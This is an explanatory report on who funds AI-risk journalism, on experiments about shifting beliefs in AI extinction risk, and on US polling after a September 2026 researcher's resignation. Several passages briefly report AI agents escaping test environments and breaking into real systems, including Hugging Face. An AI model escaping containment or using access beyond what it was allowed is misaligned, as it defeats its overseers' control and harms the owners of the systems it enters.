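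Some AI companies fund journalism directly. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Tom Rubin, the OpenAI executive in charge of such deals, said they "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". The money isn't for stories about AI, and no evidence suggests that it leads to more favourable ones, but a newsroom that depends on it has a conflict of interest whenever it covers OpenAI. The company has also bought the daily technology talk show TBPN for a sum reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) called the show's audience modest but valuable. Ownership can matter at newspapers too. The Pulitzer Center has drawn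 attention to unsigned editorials in favour of more data centres in the Washington Post, whose owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, one of the largest builders of them.

### The Tarbell Center

The best-known funder on the other side is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that began in 2022. It trains reporters for three months, then pays them to work in a newsroom for nine. Salaries now range from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Fellowship*). Past host newsrooms include TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

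Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other donors include the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the last two each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell also runs a publication, Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promises that funders have no say over what it covers.

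The sums for fellows are small by industry standards. Tarbell offered stipends of up to $50,000 in its Effective Altruism Forum advertisement for the 2025 fellowship, so stipends for 16 fellows would have cost at most $800,000. But newsrooms are short of money, so even small sums help them a lot. NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs.

A Tarbell fellow's work caused the first public row. In October 2025 NBC reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company, and that the nonprofits saw this as an attempt to intimidate them. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. The company did not dispute the reporting, but objected that Tarbell had paid the author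 and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had helped to fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

OpenAI had a point about disclosure, and NBC conceded it. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, answered a different charge, that money had shaped the story. He told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was attacking the reporter because it couldn't answer the facts. People at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of The Verge, another host, said the fellows worked under the newsroom's editors and not Tarbell's. Coefficient Giving also denied any involvement in coverage, through its communications director Naina Bajekal, who had previously been executive editor of TIME. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic or positive about AI, but thought that editors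 should hesitate before taking reporters whose salaries come from an organisation with a point of view. (His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work.)

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by the 2025 Tarbell fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so its review can't show that the fellowship changed what they wrote. Many of the stories it listed were about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which reporters with no link to effective altruism often cover. A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues at the same outlet, or with what the fellows wrote before the fellowship.

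Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, argued that Tarbell has already exercised its influence by the time it has chosen the fellows. A firewall can't prevent that. Tarbell replies that it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", and the host newsrooms also interview the candidates. Still, an advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum will attract people who already worry about AI, and every fellow takes Tarbell's course before starting work.

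Even perfectly neutral fellows would affect coverage, because a newsroom with a free AI reporter will almost certainly run more stories about AI than it would without one. This agenda-setting would happen even if no donor ever saw a draft. Funders with other concerns have the same effect. The Pulitzer Center gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects on their communities, and asks them to carry out an "impact plan" that brings their findings to policymakers. That is arguably closer to advocacy than anything in Tarbell's published terms.

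Tarbell also makes grants for individual stories. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is hostile to these grants but lists Tarbell's safeguards: an independent panel scores the applications, staff don't see stories before publication, and each funded story carries a disclosure. One of the article's complaints is that the disclosure is hard to find.

### The complaint about TIME's cover

The argument flared up again in September 2026. On 15 September, TIME published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a cover story by Billy Perrigo, Harry Booth and Naomi Nix about the growing alarm within the AI industry. The cover showed a chatbot's window with the question "How dangerous are you?" *The AI Tipping Point* begins with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier with a warning that the leading companies were racing towards AI that could improve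 itself. It then covers the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

The same day, the writer Jordan Schachtel claimed on X that Tarbell, which he called a "doomer org" under Moskovitz's control, funded two of the three reporters, and that TIME hadn't disclosed it. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, repeated the claim about Booth and Perrigo and added that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Townhall acknowledged that none of this necessarily made the concerns about AI unfounded, but it urged readers to look at the incentives behind them. Mint's *Time Magazine's 'AI Tipping Point' cover sparks debate online* reported that other users of X called the story one-sided or compared it to panic about nuclear power.

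The charge has weak points. Neither Schachtel's post nor Townhall's article gives the date or size of any payment to either reporter, and a past fellowship is a much smaller conflict than a current salary. TIME's memo of 31 August lists Perrigo as a correspondent and says that Booth, who joined in 2024, was becoming a staff writer, but it doesn't mention Tarbell. Nix had come from the Washington Post in August, and nobody accused her of a connection. "Control" also overstates Moskovitz's influence, since his money is Tarbell's largest source of funding but not its only one.

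The account of the main events didn't depend on Tarbell either. OpenAI had called the break-in at Hugging Face unprecedented, Reuters had investigated it, and Anthropic had admitted similar episodes. *La impactante tapa de la revista Time* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, described the same events in the same worried tone, but added that the testers had deliberately switched off some of the protections in several of the Anthropic cases.

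The critics have the better argument on disclosure. TIME had taken four Tarbell fellows over several years, by Tani's count, and Weiss-Blatt had already asked reporters to state who is warning, what ideas shape the warning and who pays for the work. Her rule would be just as useful in an article that quotes a company about its own product. Townhall quoted no reply from TIME. If Tarbell had ever paid either reporter, a sentence at the end of the article, like the one NBC added in 2025, would have told readers so and left the critics to argue with the story itself.

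## What do experiments show about changing beliefs on AI risk?

A few headlines or one talk about AI risk can shift some people's beliefs a little, but most people give the same answer afterwards as before. Stories about extinction don't seem to make readers care less about the harms that AI already causes. It is much less clear whether these shifts last, because in nearly all the experiments on AI, researchers question people within minutes. The best evidence on longer exposure comes from a trial about American politics, in which people followed online creators for months.

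### Extinction stories and present harms

In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, describes a similar Washington Post article from a week later, which quoted critics who said that people worried about an AI apocalypse obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. Both complaints assume that people have a limited amount of concern, so any concern about extinction reduces concern about other harms.

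If that is true of individual readers, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about biased algorithms or misinformation than people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced their samples for gender and ideology. They tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

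The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

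Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February the researchers asked only how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They later realised that this question might confuse likelihood with severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The June experiment used all three questions.

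The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
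| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
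| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found no such drop, so I would attribute the May result to chance unless someone else replicates it.

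People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since hardly anyone who thought about it would consider biased software as bad as the end of humanity. Some of the ratings probably reflect a general feeling about AI more than a considered estimate.

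### What remains of the distraction argument

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. Hoes also had no obvious wish to help people who warn of extinction, since she announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objected to that phrase but welcomed the finding. It concluded that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true", which goes further than the data. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

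The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms can also be about institutions, which an experiment with headlines can't test. If every member of a parliamentary committee cares about both deepfakes and extinction, but the committee has time for only one hearing and chooses extinction, deepfakes get no hearing even though nobody's concern about them has fallen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also distinguishes people's concern from institutions' attention. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Up to 2024, news coverage of existential risk had little room to distract from other harms, because few articles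 on AI dealt with it.

Ratings also don't force participants to choose between the two kinds of harm. A participant can rate both nine out of ten and then sign a petition about only one. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition and about AI policy, but their article reports only effects on beliefs.

### How many people in 1,000 change their answer

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, on average, than people who read nothing. That could mean that 250 of every 1,000 readers moved up one step, say from 3 to 4, while the other 750 gave the answer they would have given anyway. It could also mean that fewer people changed but some moved up two steps, or that some moved down and more moved up to make up for them. Hoes and Gilardi can't tell which of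 these happened, because they compared groups and not the same people before and after.

The number also depends on the scale. The same headlines added 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, which has nine steps from bottom to top, while the five-point scale has four. In proportion, 0.31 points equals about 0.14 on the five-point scale, or 140 people in 1,000 instead of 250.

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked them how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

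Even the net gain may be partly due to chance. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, presented as a reason to think AI threatens humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and their answers to it were similar to their answers to the others. Many people probably just forgot the number they had given a minute earlier. More participants changed their answers, in both directions, when they used a slider, on which it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

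In an early round of its survey, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 then lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The sample is tiny, but the result matters outside the survey because someone who hears a warning about AI on one podcast may well hear a rebuttal on the next.

Studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds report much larger effects. In a pilot that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation of AI. But people who have just seen such material can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and few will say it had no effect on them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*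 (2026) reports how conservatives and liberals in focus groups reacted to messages on AI risk, and concludes that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with both. Without a comparison group that heard something else, such tests show which messages listeners like, but not whether their beliefs changed.

### Alarming content and human-like language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human-like terms made little or no difference to what people believed about losing control, job losses, safety testing or AI's effect on society. Journalists often write about AI systems as if they had minds, and some critics blame this wording for public fears. Most of the 815 Americans in the experiment read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these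 readers got a version with human-like wording, such as a passage about how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other half read about "the mechanisms behind them".

The content made more difference. A separate group of 97 people read unedited extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers labelled "Doomsday". Afterwards they took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. These were about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for AI's effect on society.

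The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, however, was inconclusive. An article can apparently turn people against AI without clearly convincing them of the danger it describes, though 97 people are too few to be sure. The researchers also asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading, which could have hidden a change in belief or created the false appearance of one.

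### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported change comes from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke to about 180 people for 13 minutes. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) report anonymous polls of the audience from the start and end of the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

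Kestin and Soares asked listeners for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%, although 54 gave the same answer both times. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value, so the median jumped 20 points once enough people had moved up a range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

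Most of the change came from people who knew less about the subject.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
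| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book warning of human extinction, and before the talk 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of that risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A talk that changes beliefs in such an audience might have no effect on a random sample of Americans, or it might have a larger effect because more of them would be new to the arguments.

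Kestin and Soares also had no control group, so their polls can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour on a frightening subject among people who were worried about it. Answering the same question twice may also have prompted some people to show that they had been listening. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the true change was smaller. (The two people who reported the results were also the two people on the stage, and they acknowledge most of these limits themselves.)

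The pattern by familiarity is probably more informative than the 70%, although it rests on small groups and on people's own ratings of what they knew. It fits the results of a much longer study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither materially changed the other's views. Arguments about AI risk may persuade people mostly when they first hear them.

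### Months with a creator

In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues tested the effects of months of exposure to the same creators. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and randomly assigned many of them to follow five new creators from August to December 2024.

The researchers assigned some participants creators who posted mostly about politics from a progressive standpoint. Others got creators who posted mainly about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities but had joined a programme that helped them make occasional videos about health, climate, democracy or the economy. A third group got creators who avoided politics, to measure the effect of extra time on social media by itself. One comparison group received the programme's messages by text and email, and another received nothing.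 To encourage people to watch, the researchers offered some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators. The main results are for these quiz-takers, who watched 11 to 15 videos per creator.

By the eve of the election, followers of progressive creators held more liberal policy views than followers of non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 540 in every 1,000 followers of progressive creators would be to the left of the comparison group's midpoint, instead of 500. Part of this gap arose because followers of non-political creators became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because those followers spent more time on platforms where right-wing content was doing well, and people who follow a new creator also see the platform's other content.

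Hoes and Gilardi's 0.25-point change would be about 0.2 standard deviations if answers on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is a reasonable guess. That would move about 80 people in 1,000 across the middle, twice as many as months of following creators did. But the headlines had no competition, and participants answered a narrow question about exactly what they had just read. The creators' followers answered broad questions about politics during a presidential campaign, often long after watching any particular video, which makes their smaller change more impressive.

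Trust in creators seems to matter as well as the number of political videos people watch. Only 20% of the videos by the mainly non-political creators were about politics, compared with 77% for the political creators. If participants watched a typical mix, those assigned to the mainly non-political creators saw about a dozen political videos and those assigned to the political creators saw perhaps 40 to 60, yet both groups' policy views changed by similar amounts. Participants rated the mainly non-political creators as more informative and trustworthy, and opinions changed most among people who felt closest to their creators. The text messages, which covered similar issues, generally had less effect. This fits Horton and Wohl's idea of para-social interaction, but the researchers did not assign levels of trust, so people who trust easily may simply be easier to persuade.

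Followers can also lose trust in an influencer. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York of people who had long commented on particular Instagram influencers' posts. These followers drew back when the influencers suddenly began posting about the war between Israel and Hamas. A month-long field experiment with college students, by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, found no change in attitudes. A comedian who devotes one episode to AI may persuade more people than one who talks only about AI, but this is uncertain, and the creators Chmel and colleagues studied weren't talking about AI.

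### Does the change last, and does anyone act on it?

The experiments on AI risk don't show what participants believed a week later, because Hoes and Gilardi, Hou's team, AI Impacts and the Harvard event all measured beliefs soon after people had read or heard the message.

In the creator trial, the shifts in opinion were clearest just before the election and weaker in January. In January, however, quiz-takers who had followed progressive creators still favoured liberal over conservative causes in their donations by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups. They also kept watching the creators after the payments stopped. There is some evidence of lasting change on other subjects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which a chatbot that answered a person's own reasons for believing in a conspiracy theory reduced that belief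 "durably and substantially". News stories are very different from these tailored conversations because they give everyone the same reasons.

Getting people to act is harder than changing their beliefs. Chmel and colleagues found no sign that following the creators increased voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activity. They point out that turnout in 2024 was already unusually high, which left less room for an increase. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised test with 1,654 people, found that an emotional letter from a person or child of the future did no better than a factual climate report at raising support for climate policy or willingness to donate. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public mobilisation on AI either, and that nearer harms such as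 job losses have more potential to mobilise people.

These effects will probably be smaller outside the experiments. Hou's team dropped 85 of their 900 responses because the readers had failed a comprehension test, but a newspaper's audience includes people who skim. Attention is an even bigger problem online. Among participants in the creator trial who shared their YouTube histories, quiz-takers watched six to eight videos per assigned creator. People who had only received a recommendation, or a dollar for each creator they followed, watched about one extra video per creator at most. If persuasion rises in proportion to viewing, the 40 people in 1,000 would fall to five or six. On the other hand, Chmel and colleagues think their results may understate creators' influence on their real followers, because someone who finds a creator on their own and stays for years will trust that person more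 than a participant paid to watch.

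## What did the September 2026 warnings change in public opinion?

The September 2026 warnings quickly made AI a higher priority for American voters, though it still ranked in the lower half of their priorities. The warnings probably changed beliefs much less, because about half of Americans already thought in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Liberals' and conservatives' views on AI had also begun to diverge well before September.

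### From a break-in to late-night television

In July, before the September warnings, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also escaped a test environment and got into real computer systems.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, the researcher featured in TIME's cover story, wrote on X that he was leaving Anthropic. In *Gambling with our lives*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. He also warned that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Wall Street Journal published his warning the same day, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN. On Wednesday Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban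 superintelligence.

Some of the coverage was misleading. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, though X counts views, not people. Fortune's headline described what Coxon had seen in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic and spent only four months at Anthropic, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about where the industry was going. Someone who read only the headline would probably have imagined a veteran who had witnessed something specific. But he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to argue that he was promoting the company, though he still holds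 shares in OpenAI.

A Wall Street Journal story, republished by the Hindustan Times, follows the news through the rest of that week. The posts by Coxon and an Anthropic colleague collected hundreds of millions of views. Talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel asked why people weren't taking the issue more seriously, and actor Matt Damon and singer Sheryl Crow joined in. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him what was going on. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had sold more copies on Wednesday than it usually sold in a week.

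The best evidence of how unusual the week was comes from Wikipedia, where page views of the article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record high. People generally have to look for an encyclopedia article, unlike a post on X, so the record means that more people looked the subject up that week than in July, when the news of the hacks broke, or in the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in AI development.

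Some people heard the warnings second-hand, as Katz and Lazarsfeld would have predicted. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, watched the CNN interview and sent the clip to her group chats to support her argument that people trust AI too much. Her friends therefore heard the warning together with her opinion, which was not about extinction. A few agreed with her, and others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend". Reactions also varied by social circle. An executive coach who spoke with about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event that Thursday said none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

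### A film that did much less

Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* had covered the same danger in March, to mixed reviews. "I had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact," he told the Wall Street Journal. The week Coxon resigned, Roher's friends and family started calling him to ask how worried they should be.

The cinema release could hardly have changed national opinion. It sold roughly 110,000 tickets, or one for every 2,400 American adults, so a typical poll of 1,000 people would not have included anyone who had bought one. Even if the film had persuaded its whole audience, no national poll could have detected the change.

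The resignation had several advantages over the film. It followed two real incidents, and the person resigning gave up money to speak. It was also news, so people heard about it from several sources at once without choosing to, which is how agenda-setting is supposed to work. A film can't easily do the same because people must choose to see it. But the two events came six months apart, and nobody knows how the film would have done if it had opened in September. Netflix was due to release it on 15 September, the day TIME published its cover story, so every later poll measures public opinion after all three events.

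### What Americans believed before September

From 23 to 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely" (53% combined, after rounding). In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI.

Many respondents were probably expressing unease about AI more than making a forecast. Just before the question about AI destroying humanity, only 47% of the same people said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative. And 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% expected this but also expected AI to become too intellectually advanced for humans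 to control. The results for these predictions include no "not sure" answers, although 13% had given that answer to the question about AI's effect on humanity.

Concern about extinction from AI was already common in 2023. YouGov asked 20,810 adults that April how concerned they were that AI might wipe out the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions had put people in a gloomy frame of mind. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens, in which it changed the question order, included other possible causes of extinction and let people call the idea impossible. The result was again 46%.

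In the second poll, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than for nuclear weapons alone, so naming a cause seems to make people more worried. In a later YouGov survey of several Western countries, only 9–16% in each country picked AI or robots as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53–65% picked nuclear war.

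### What they believed afterwards

Pollsters were quick to ask about AI after the resignation. The London firm Public First surveyed adults online for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown. CBS News commissioned a YouGov survey, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In his newsletter, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from the Democratic pollster David Shor. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

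| Poll | When | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico/Public First (Blaze Media) | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
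| CBS/YouGov (CBS News) | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | "Most" |
| David Shor (thezvi) | After the resignation | US voters | Likelihood that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
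| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026 | US adults | Risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% high risk |

Poll results from autumn 2026 range from 33% to 73%. Opinion can't have moved that much in a few weeks, but the questions set very different thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% could honestly tell Quinnipiac University that she is very concerned, tell Politico that the risk is moderate or that it isn't, and tell ABC that it isn't high. In the Politico poll, 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who chose "moderate". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described all of them as people who "fear" the end of humanity.

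For the same reason, the difference between 53% in October 2025 and 63% or 73% in September 2026 is weak evidence of a rise. Ten points is well outside the margin of error, but saying that AI *will* destroy humanity is a stronger claim than calling the risk moderate.

Only a question repeated in the same words can show whether opinion changed. The clearest example is from Quinnipiac University, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, which the pollsters described as little changed. This is some evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general. Beliefs about extinction may still have changed, because someone can become afraid of a catastrophe in 2035 and still find a chatbot useful for writing emails.

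### Support for slowing down

After the warnings, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, but many had already wanted this in 2023. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, between 57% and 61% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on whether the question mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and whether it also gave the critics' side. Support was therefore no higher after the warnings, though a six-month pause on some systems is a smaller step than a pause with no stated end.

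CBS News reported that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, since most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Quinnipiac University found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems temporarily, until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

### A year's rise in salience in one week

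Shor's polling is the best evidence of a change. He reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Worries about jobs or electricity bills had been growing for months, so they don't explain such a sudden rise. Coxon's warning is one possible cause, but the UN's human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety the same week, Coxon's colleague had also posted a warning, and every major outlet was covering all of it. The cause was probably the burst of coverage as a whole.

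But AI started from a low level. Shor said it now ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about the same as crime.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, is consistent with this. It reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterm elections, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%, and AI was just behind gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%). Respondents could call more than one issue very important, and the average voter did so for about eight of the 16, so AI was slightly less important to voters than the typical issue on the list. The question doesn't show which part of AI they had in mind. In the same survey, 61% disliked political leaders who supported data centres near them, and 8% liked such leaders.

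Before September, people who study public opinion had wondered what it would take to make AI a major issue. In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs said he feared it would take a crisis. The magazine's director of political data compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The events of September only partly test the idea that it would take a crisis, because the hacks, though real, did limited damage, and the catastrophe people were discussing remained a prediction.

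### Liberals and conservatives

The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

The September warnings probably explain little of this. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a similar shift among liberals in a survey from June, three months before Coxon resigned. The share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63%. That 18-point increase is almost the same as the 19 points YouGov found with a different question. The share fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and barely changed among moderates in both parties.

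The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 because the two parties moved in opposite directions. The share fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats.

More recently, pollsters have asked partisans about the danger in other ways. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for the Economist, and in an earlier survey YouGov asked about technology in general.

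| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | By March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Blaze Media) | 13–15 September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
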